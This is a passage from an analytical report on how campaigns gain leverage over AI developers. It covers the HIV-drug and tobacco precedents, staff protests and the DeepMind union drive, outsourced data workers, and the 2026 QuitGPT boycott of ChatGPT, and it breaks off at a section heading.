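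More than 60 developing countries later used the flexibility in the patent rules to buy generics on a large scale, and 17 of them issued compulsory or government-use licences. By 2010 the most common treatment cost as little as $67 a year, and more than five million people in developing countries were receiving HIV medicines.

### What the campaign added to competition and government action

Cipla made its offer before the companies dropped their suit and months before the Doha Declaration, so neither event can explain it. The fall from $10,000 to $350 was about 97 per cent of the eventual fall to $67. *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* explains that Cipla could make the drugs because India's 1970 patent law did not allow patents on medicines themselves. An Indian government had made that decision decades before the campaign.

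Competition then pushed the price down further. *A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) analysed 17,646 donor-funded purchases by 115 countries. The price of the most common Indian-made combination fell from $414 a year in 2003 to $74 in 2008, while the number of Indian suppliers rose from four to ten. In 2008 the brand companies' discounted prices for the same drugs were 4.5 to 7.7 times as high. Waning and colleagues attribute the price falls mainly to generic competition, though they say activists, governments and foundations helped spur that competition.

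But a low price doesn't help a country that can't legally import the drug or can't pay for it. In early 2001, a generic version of the HIV drug stavudine cost a thirty-fourth of what the brand-name version cost in South Africa, but a patent blocked its import. Students, researchers and activists pressured Yale University, which owned the patent, until it renegotiated its licence with the manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb. Critics of Russell Athletic put similar pressure on universities a few years later.

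The other obstacle was funding. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* reports that UN agencies, academics and major donors had argued for spending on prevention and against paying for treatment in poor countries, and it credits patients' groups and their allies with breaking the deadlock. An international fund and a large American programme later paid for much of the treatment. The campaign probably had its main effect on whether countries could buy generics and who would pay for them. It had much less effect on what generics cost to make.

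The drug companies dropped a lawsuit and lost control over prices in many countries, but few patients in those countries could have paid $10,000 a year anyway. The companies kept their patents in rich countries. 't Hoen and colleagues report that industrialised governments put strong pressure on middle-income countries, which were potentially lucrative markets, not to use the flexibilities. India had to start granting patents on medicines in 2005, and by 2008 the drug combinations that WHO would soon recommend cost three to four times as much as the older one. The gains for patients were enormous, but they are little evidence of whether campaigners could have won if they had threatened the industry's main source of profit.

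### Whether governments would have acted anyway

Marten and Smith (2017) argue in *State Support* that researchers give networks of campaigners too much credit and governments too little. The tobacco negotiations could begin only after governments had voted for them at WHO. Governments also approved and ratified the treaty, and they funded WHO, which provided money to help create the NGO alliance. Brazil and Thailand had already made progress against smoking at home and saw the treaty as a chance to gain influence abroad. Marten and Smith think states used the NGOs to shift other states' positions, because NGOs could take approaches that diplomats could not.

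This argument is persuasive about how the treaty began, since the call for negotiations came four years before the alliance existed. It explains the final text less well, because governments disagreed about how strong the treaty should be, and Jacob's account suggests the NGOs helped one side win. Marten and Smith themselves call the researchers and advocates "crucial".

Governments had their own reasons to want cheaper HIV medicines. At one point, three patented drugs out of 17 took up 75 per cent of the Brazilian AIDS programme's drug budget. South Africa's government also had good reason to act, but under President Thabo Mbeki it resisted providing HIV drugs in public hospitals, even though it had defended its Medicines Act in court. The Treatment Action Campaign sued, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the drug nevirapine available to prevent mothers from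 passing HIV to their babies. Campaigners in both cases seem to have strengthened willing governments and pushed hesitant ones. There is little sign that they could force a determined opponent such as the United States, which signed the tobacco treaty but never ratified it.

### How law deals with the problem of rivals

Both campaigns began with advantages. The harm was visible and easy to trace. Smoking kills about seven million people a year, and people with AIDS were dying without the effective drugs that patients elsewhere received. WHO and the WTO already had authority over the rules that campaigners wanted to write or change. Some governments stood to save money or lives by acting. Harm from AI is often harder to trace to one company, and many governments expect to gain more from the technology than from restricting it.

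The rules that campaigners wanted also applied to every competitor at once. Suppose two cigarette companies each earn $100 million a year before advertising costs and spend $20 million on advertising, leaving each with $80 million. If one stops advertising alone, it saves $20 million but loses $40 million in sales to its rival, so it ends up with $60 million. If a law stops both, neither can take the other's customers, but fewer people start smoking, so each might earn $70 million. Both companies would still oppose the law, but it would cost each of them $10 million, half as much as stopping alone.

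A law also avoids the cartel suspicions that hurt the soy pact, because companies obeying the same statute haven't made an agreement with each other.

Unlike the campaigners against IHC Caland, AIDS activists in the medicines campaign wanted competitors to step in and make the drugs, because the patent holders would not supply them at a price poor patients could afford. Every patent holder faced the threat of a compulsory licence, and some responded by voluntarily licensing generic makers.

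Law solves the problem of rivals only where governments enforce it. If Hoffman and colleagues are right about the shift in marketing, strict laws in Europe made poorer countries more attractive to cigarette companies. China also ratified the treaty, but state-owned companies sell most of the country's cigarettes. Paraje and colleagues found that smoking among Chinese people under 25 rose from 10.7 per cent in the year of ratification to 13.1 per cent ten years later. A government with a large stake in its own AI developers might enforce an AI treaty just as weakly.

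## Leverage through the workers AI developers depend on

Campaigners who doubt that governments will restrain AI developers can seek leverage through the companies' employees instead. In 2018, Google employees got the company to give up a military contract and publish limits on what it would build. In 2026, they opposed a much broader military deal but failed to stop it. Some of them are now trying to form the first union at a frontier AI lab.

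### When a refusal to work is costly

Workers who refuse to work have the most leverage when they are scarce, when replacements take a long time to find and train, and when many refuse at once. A legal right to bargain over the issue also helps, because an employer with no duty to negotiate can ignore complaints. Researchers at AI developers are scarce and slow to replace, but they seldom act together, and hardly any have a union that their employer must bargain with.

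Suppose a company needs two months to replace a member of a 20-person team. If one person resigns each month, the team is never more than two people short, and the others can probably cover the work. If ten resign on the same day, the team loses half its staff for two months, and the company might lose its lead over a rival. A two-month strike by the same ten people would do similar damage without requiring any of them to resign.

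It is hard to tell how scarce these workers are. Union supporters at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, told Steinhorn (2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*) that the lab worries a lot about losing researchers and hasn't laid anyone off in years. But union supporters have a motive to believe that they are hard to replace. Elsewhere in the company, Google has since June offered staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland money to leave, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan*).

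Both accounts could be accurate, because Google employs far more people than the few who know how to train its best models. The difference between these groups matters for campaigns that rely on staff across the whole company. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Reis cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who attributes earlier staff campaigns to a shared culture as well as scarce talent. That culture may be harder to maintain in a company where many people fear for their jobs.

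### How Google's staff stopped Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

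The protest constrained Google, which gave up the contract and, for a time, the chance to bid for similar work. It probably would not have done so otherwise. But the direct cost was small for a company of Google's size. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and that it worked by making controversial projects not worth continuing.

Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025, almost seven years after making it. An anonymous DeepMind employee says in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that the lab's safety and responsibility team had no say in the change, and that Google ignored a petition against it from several hundred staff. As with Nike's code of conduct, employees had no contract they could enforce.

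The principles had also allowed Google to serve other military customers. Google shares a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to the same DeepMind employee, a whistleblower revealed in 2025 that the Israeli military was using Google's Gemini models to analyse drone footage, similar to the work Google's staff had refused to do for the Pentagon in 2018.

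### Why opposition failed in 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter supporting those limits and asking their employers to keep to them. Organizing across companies was a sensible tactic because a company under pressure from its own staff can always argue that a rival will take the contract.

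Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from accepting similar terms. His account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, describes months of private persuasion. In his own time, he wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He also made his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in. But nobody evaluated the framework, and Google quietly signed. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

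Turner's account gives only one side, but it suggests that access to sympathetic senior people achieves little when the company can refuse without consequence.

In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. By early May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with Google and six other AI companies, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). OpenAI also accepted such terms.

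Google staff probably lost mainly because refusing the Pentagon had become much riskier for the company, though fewer of them also signed than in 2018. Google risked one contract and some goodwill then. By 2026 it had just seen the government try to cut a competitor off from every military contractor in the country, and staff would have had to threaten Google with something worse to win.

The Pentagon also needed less from Google's staff than it had in 2018. Maven required engineers to build a system for a particular military task, so engineers could delay it by refusing. Gemini already existed, and a model that summarises company reports can also summarise intelligence reports. The DeepMind employee in ZNetwork acknowledges that engineers can now contribute to military AI without intending to. To withhold their labour from the Pentagon, they would have to stop working on Gemini altogether,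 which is a lot to ask of people who object to only one of its customers.

Staff may also have influenced Anthropic's refusal, though less openly. The same employee quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that his staff would rather give up working with the Pentagon than accept uses that might undermine democratic values. A company that recruits people by appealing to its mission has reason to fear losing them if it abandons that mission. But Amodei may have refused out of his own convictions, which are hard to separate from his staff's influence.

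After the deal, some Google employees who opposed it left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, stopped work the day after the announcement by using up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The publicity seems to have had some effect, since DeepMind then moved to change a lifelong non-disparagement clause in its contracts that she had criticised. However, the Pentagon agreement stayed in place, and the union campaign lost a committed member when she left.

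### Letters and resignations over the pace of AI

Other employees have objected to how fast their companies are building more capable models. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*).

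This letter had nearly twice as many signatories as the one against Google's Pentagon deal, but they asked less of any employer. They wanted governments to create a framework, and nobody had to threaten to stop work. That approach makes sense if the problem is competition, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. It also explains how executives could sign alongside their staff, since a company can support such a framework and keep developing at full speed until governments agree on one.

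In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control. The resignation caused a furore, according to AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Biddle describes a wave of researchers leaving AI companies over similar fears. Resigning makes a warning more credible because the person gives up a very good salary to make it. But one resignation rarely delays a model, and a company that loses its most worried employees may then face less internal opposition.

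Chief executives have called for a slower pace too. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said it would be good if AI developed somewhat more slowly, and that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Other chief executives made similar calls later that year.

The companies did not visibly slow down. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, counted Google DeepMind's 18 November release as its fourth in seven weeks. Anthropic released stronger models the same month and raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. The executives had mostly asked for everyone to slow down together, so it would be unfair to call this simple hypocrisy, but a request that depends on every competitor agreeing commits them to very little.

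Staff at AI companies could make civil society's demands harder to ignore. If a few hundred researchers at each of the leading companies promised to stop work on a given date unless their employers all agreed to an independent safety review, no company would fear falling behind the others by agreeing. But each researcher would have to trust strangers at rival companies to keep the promise. Dockers coordinate similar action through unions that have existed for generations.

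### The union drive at DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind in London are trying to build such an organisation. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the lab voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. Nolan reported that only union members voted. The union has not said how many there were, so the figure doesn't show what most of the staff want.

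The drive covers only staff tied to the London office. The unions put that group at over 1,000 in May, and by December Steinhorn put it at 1,200. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly. A victory in London would not give staff in those offices bargaining rights, and Google could ask them to take over some of the work during a strike.

British law sets out the route to recognition, and the unions have now followed most of it:

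1. The unions ask the employer to recognise them voluntarily, and it has ten working days to answer. The CWU and Unite, a larger union, wrote to Google in early May 2026. Google declined but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service.
2. The two sides have 20 working days to negotiate, which they can extend by agreement. If the talks fail, the unions can turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union, as Muvija M (2026), in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, explained. The unions filed for recognition on 12 November.
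3. The committee checks that the application meets the legal tests. If the two sides disagree about which workers the union would represent, known as the bargaining unit, the committee decides.
4. The committee can recognise a union without a ballot if most of the unit already belongs to it. Otherwise the workers vote. On 1 December the DeepMind vote was still to come.

The definition of the bargaining unit can decide the result. If 720 of DeepMind's 1,200 London staff supported the union, they would make up 60 per cent of the lab but only about 10 per cent of the 7,000 people Google employs in Britain. Employers can contest the definition for some time. At the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, the two sides could not agree on whether to include managers, and the dispute went to the committee, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*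 (2026).

Some cases move quickly. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2025) on Sapphire Technologies, a small firm in Glasgow, gave the CWU recognition without a ballot 15 weeks after the union applied. The CWU waited over a year in a case against Apple, a much bigger company, and the Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) on an Apple shop in Cambridge declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

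The Employment Rights Act 2025 has made union recognition easier. Under the old rules, a union needed a majority of votes and the support of at least 40 per cent of the whole bargaining unit, which at DeepMind would mean 480 people. Now it needs only the majority. The organisers still hope that more than half the staff will vote. A union that won with 200 votes would have the right to negotiate, but Google would have little reason to fear a strike.

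The same law has given unions a right to enter workplaces since 30 October, and employers that keep refusing them access can be fined up to £500,000. Days later, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change*). Prospect had reached a similar agreement with Meta in September. These agreements show how much a national legislature can help unions, but that help is local and does nothing for an engineer in California.

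### What a recognised union could bargain over

The staff's main demands go beyond pay. They want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the promise it removed in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and what the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls a "right of moral refusal", which would let employees decline certain projects.

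The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind thinks staff can negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The law largely supports the company. When the committee orders recognition, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but it does not have to reach an agreement. It has to negotiate over other subjects only if it agrees to do so. The unions asked to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.

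Even if the staff win the ballot, Google could refuse to discuss the Pentagon. The staff would then have to put pressure on the company in some other way, most obviously by striking. The CWU has already talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about employment matters, such as pay, conditions or duties. In 1977 a union at the BBC threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal stopped the union because the dispute was political. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the union could have made the dispute lawful by asking for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts.

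DeepMind staff are asking for a very similar term, so their demand for a right of refusal may be legally stronger than a demand to end the Pentagon contract. The demand is still legally risky, because a judge in a later case doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by asking for a clause.

A right of refusal might also constrain Google less than its supporters hope. If 5 people in a team of 100 refuse a military project, a manager can give the work to the other 95. Refusals become a serious obstacle only if so many people refuse that the company can't staff the project, or if those who refuse have skills nobody else has. And if the military uses the standard version of Gemini, there may be no separate project to refuse. An ethics body that could block a contract would constrain Google much more, which is one reason to expect Google to resist it harder.

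Recognition could still help less directly. It would give employees an organisation that keeps going after the publicity fades and could call a lawful strike over pay when Google badly needed to finish a model. The DeepMind employee in ZNetwork also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding in London, where their staff could use the same law. One organiser told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees were interested in organising too, partly because they were concerned about who controls the company.

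### Why outsourcing weakens data workers

Data workers and content moderators have far less leverage than DeepMind's researchers, though developers depend on their work too. Data workers label examples and rate answers to train models. Moderators remove violent or abusive posts from social networks. Developers usually buy this work from contractors, often in low-wage countries.

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Doubling a $2 wage would have raised OpenAI's cost by about 16 per cent, a trivial amount for the company. But the workers had no contract with OpenAI and could bargain only with Sama, which risked losing the business to a cheaper competitor.

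A developer can also leave. In 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya, and its workers there lost their income with almost no notice. Labelling is easier to move than cargo, because the work arrives over the internet and often doesn't need to happen on a particular day. Moderators are in a somewhat stronger position, since harmful posts pile up as soon as they stop working. Specialists such as doctors who check a model's medical answers are harder to replace than labellers or moderators.

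Kenyan workers have gone to court to try to hold Meta responsible as well as its contractor, Sama. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts, sued both companies, alleging that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Meta, more than 180 moderators brought another case over the loss of their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could proceed.

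That ruling matters because a company loses much of the benefit of outsourcing if workers can sue it directly. But the moderators won only the chance to prove their case, and Meta had already moved the work to another contractor. Moderators in Ghana were preparing similar claims by 2025.

Unions have also begun to organise across the supply chain. In April 2025 UNI, one of the two global federations that signed the Bangladesh Accord, helped launch an alliance of content moderators' unions in Nairobi. The alliance wants technology companies to take responsibility for pay, mental health care and union rights at their contractors. Organising across countries makes sense because a union in one country can't stop a company from moving the work to another. But most clothing brands signed the Accord only after the Rana Plaza factory collapse, and moderators' injuries are mostly psychological and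 much less visible, so they may put less pressure on companies to sign a similar agreement.

The International Labour Organization's 2026 standard on platform work covers people who get work through apps and websites, as many data labellers do. It is likely to help them more than moderators whom a contractor employs directly in an office, who may gain little from it. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and a government that hopes to attract outsourcing work has a reason to delay ratifying.

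### Whether automation will end staff leverage

Automation could soon weaken researchers' leverage, as *AI safety has 12 months left* predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) provides some evidence, measuring how well AI agents did tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That rate can double at most once more, but the increase and OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 make it hard to assume that researchers will stay scarce.

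Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Strikers might hope to disrupt monitoring, because a training run that fails unnoticed can waste a great deal of money. But OpenAI could probably now use agents to keep much of this work going through a short strike. It would have more trouble with the software that delivers its models to customers.

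These figures don't show that agents could replace half of the researchers. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept many of the hardest for themselves. Someone also has to check the agents' answers, since half of them are wrong. A task of a few hours is also much smaller than deciding what to work on for the next six months.

Automation could increase some researchers' leverage for a while. Suppose a lab needs 100 researchers today, and in a year 20 researchers who direct AI agents can do the same work. If one of those 20 leaves, the lab loses 5 per cent of its output instead of 1 per cent. The 20 would also find it easier to agree on a plan than 100 would. But the company could choose them partly for their loyalty and pay them extremely well, and the other 80 would have no leverage.

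DeepMind's organisers have concluded that they should unionise now, before Google can say it no longer needs them. They also want assurances about redundancies caused by automation. Google would not have to bargain over those assurances, because they fall outside pay, hours and holidays, but British law requires an employer to consult a recognised union before making large numbers of staff redundant.

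## Leverage through customers and the 2026 ChatGPT boycott

Unlike some of its staff, an AI developer's customers can leave without risking their careers. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and it grew quickly when OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI tightened the contract within three days but kept it. In May, ChatGPT's mobile app passed a billion monthly users.

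### From a political donation to a Pentagon contract

QuitGPT began with a complaint about money in politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, according to *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that their first Instagram post got 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*). They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's political funds, and the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

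The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then made the second demand urgent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, gives the order of events:

1. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". If it refused, he would end its contract, which was worth up to $200 million, and label it a national security risk.
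2. Dario Amodei refused to give up Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, adding that current systems were too unreliable for such weapons.
3. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.
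4. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI published the main terms on 28 February.

Altman had supported Anthropic's position, and he said OpenAI's contract contained the same safeguards, but many users thought he had taken advantage of a rival's punishment. They posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

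### What a 295 per cent jump means

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in one day that Saturday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday. Downloads of Claude rose by 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US app store.

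An increase of 295 per cent means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but the total depends on the starting number. If an app has 50 million American users and 20,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day, a 295 per cent increase raises that to 79,000. The extra 59,000 people are about 0.1 per cent of the app's users, and the company would barely notice the loss unless the higher rate continued for weeks.

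Claude's growth rates also looked dramatic partly because it started small. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If Claude's audience had grown by half in a week, and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 1 per cent of its audience.

The number of people who open an app each day is more informative. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but some of that drop may have reflected the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Compared with the previous week, the fall was 2 per cent. Even daily use is an imperfect guide to lost revenue, because people can delete the app while still paying for a subscription, or cancel and keep using the free version.

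The app data are also estimates, and the companies that produce them disagree. Appfigures calculated that Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads on 28 February, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows ChatGPT still ahead on that day and the next.

### How many people joined the boycott

QuitGPT's own totals were much larger, but they combined different kinds of action. On 2 March the campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action by cancelling a subscription, sharing a boycott message or signing up on its website (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Within days the figure was 2.5 million. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported it as the number of people who had already left ChatGPT, although it also explained that the total included pledges and social media shares.

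The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined through social media and the petition. They estimated that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, fewer than one for every twenty people who joined. Psst.org had not verified either figure. The organisers also said that uninstalls rose by almost 600 per cent after the Pentagon deal, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day.

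Two hundred thousand cancellations would still be a good result for a volunteer campaign. For comparison, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), though most didn't pay.

### How OpenAI changed the contract

The terms OpenAI published on 28 February let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". They ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with the limits defined by existing law. Critics saw a gap in the word "private". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that American agencies can buy people's locations, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers, and that the original wording would have left this data available.

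On 2 March OpenAI added two clauses to its agreement with the Pentagon and published them in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). One forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans at home. The other applies the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

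The change closed a gap but left others. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about information on Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. The published weapons clause did not change, and it stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI answered that its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety controls, and so could not power such weapons. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

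The new clauses also protect only Americans, although QuitGPT had appealed to people worldwide. A subscriber in Germany or Brazil who cancelled over surveillance got no new protection.

### Whether customers caused the change

OpenAI almost certainly would not have reopened the contract that weekend without the backlash. According to Axios, Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, to rework the terms. In a message to staff that he later made public, Altman wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

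It is much harder to say whose objections mattered most. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credits both the employees who publicly questioned the deal and the users who left. OpenAI could see its own cancellations as they happened, so customers may have put pressure on it before any outside firm published data. King's research on earlier boycotts would suggest the company worried more about its reputation than about lost subscriptions.

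The content of the amendment suggests that staff and outside critics influenced it more than customers did, since customers who cancel tell the company that they are angry but not which clause to rewrite. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the first wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways in which AI could make legal surveillance possible (TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*). The new clause on purchased data directly answers this legal or technical objection. Some OpenAI employees had also signed the February letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Altman wrote his apology for staff before posting it publicly.

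Customers, employees and reporters probably increased one another's influence on OpenAI. News coverage of the uninstalls made the dispute look like a commercial problem, and employees could point to that coverage in internal arguments. QuitGPT held its rally outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, the day after OpenAI published the new clauses, so the rally could have influenced them only if the company knew it was coming.

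The concession also required OpenAI to give up very little. It had said from the start that it opposed domestic mass surveillance, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI kept the contract, whereas Google made a much larger concession to protest in 2018 when it gave one up.

### ChatGPT's users over the following months

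ChatGPT was losing ground in the United States before anyone protested about the Pentagon. Apptopia tracks the seven leading chatbot apps and calculates each one's share of their daily users. Its figures for early 2026 show how the market changed before and after OpenAI announced the deal at the end of February:

| US share of daily users | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
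| February | 42% | nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 percentage points in both February and March. If the reaction to the deal had driven away large numbers of users, the March fall should have been clearly bigger. Apptopia reported that the seven apps together grew by 5 per cent in March, which implies that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by roughly 3 per cent that month. ChatGPT might have regained some users without the protests, so the boycott could still explain part of the loss.

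Claude's growth sped up sharply, with 167 per cent more daily users in March than in February. Politics was one possible reason, but Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl in February, mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and had made it easier to import a chatbot's memory of past conversations. Apptopia judged in its March edition that Claude's success came largely from a better product and advertising. Sensor Tower, in a later report, attributed more of it to the boycott. Huang (2026) wrote in *State of AI 2026* that many people who had uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude.

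Uninstalls stayed high for more than a weekend. They peaked in the week of 9–15 March at about 200 per cent above ChatGPT's average. Bonifield (2026) reported that they were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April. ChatGPT had gained many users over that year, so some increase was to be expected. But ChatGPT soon regained its lead in new downloads, and led Claude every day from 6 March until Huang's report was published in June.

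ChatGPT kept growing worldwide. By June it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to The American Bazaar. QuitGPT was still campaigning that month.

### How easily paying customers switch

Card payments are better evidence of subscriptions than app downloads are. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, tracks payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between January 2021 and April 2026. It uses anonymised American card records covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions.

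In April 2026, only 2.9 per cent of consumers paid at least one of the four companies, and 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI. Nearly all of those who paid had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

Between 20 and 45 per cent of AI subscribers were still paying after a year, depending on the company. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) puts OpenAI at about 45 per cent and Anthropic at 30, compared with roughly 70 per cent for Netflix and Spotify in the same data. More people switched providers when a company released an important new model.

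Egan and colleagues then built a statistical model of how people choose between services. They found that some people value AI much more than others, but that most only weakly prefer one company's product to another's. Someone who likes ChatGPT will probably like Claude too. As the products have become more similar, fewer customers have seen a reason to pay for two.

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the data leave out free users and company accounts and can't show why somebody cancelled. A person who left ChatGPT in March over the Pentagon looks the same in these records as one who left for a better coding assistant.

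### Why it is easier to boycott one company than all of them

When customers have little loyalty to a developer, they lose little by boycotting it alone. Suppose a subscriber thinks ChatGPT is worth $40 a month to her and Claude $38, and each costs $20. If she switches to Claude, she is $2 a month worse off. If she boycotts both and no other service will do, she loses $20 a month, the difference between ChatGPT's value to her and its price. The customers who value AI most would lose even more by boycotting both.

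Usage data suggest that few heavy users would join a general boycott of AI. Apptopia found that hardly any of the heaviest users stop using AI altogether from one month to the next, while half of the most casual users do. Such a boycott would therefore tend to attract people who were likely to stop anyway.

In March, QuitGPT recommended Gemini as one alternative to ChatGPT, but in April Google made its own Pentagon deal on very similar terms. Customers who had followed the advice were now paying another company that worked with the Pentagon. If every major developer accepts such a contract, people who object to it have to use smaller services or open models, or give up the technology.

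A boycott of one company can still influence its competitors by rewarding those that behave better. Anthropic lost a government contract but gained millions of users, which partly offset the loss. But Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon in April, after seeing those gains. The prospect of attracting OpenAI's former customers evidently didn't outweigh what Google expected to gain from the deal or feared from refusing it.

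Many people also use more than one chatbot, so someone can download Claude in protest and still use ChatGPT every day. In a Recon Analytics survey that ended in September 2026, 52 per cent of AI users named a second tool that they used regularly.

### What lost subscriptions would cost OpenAI

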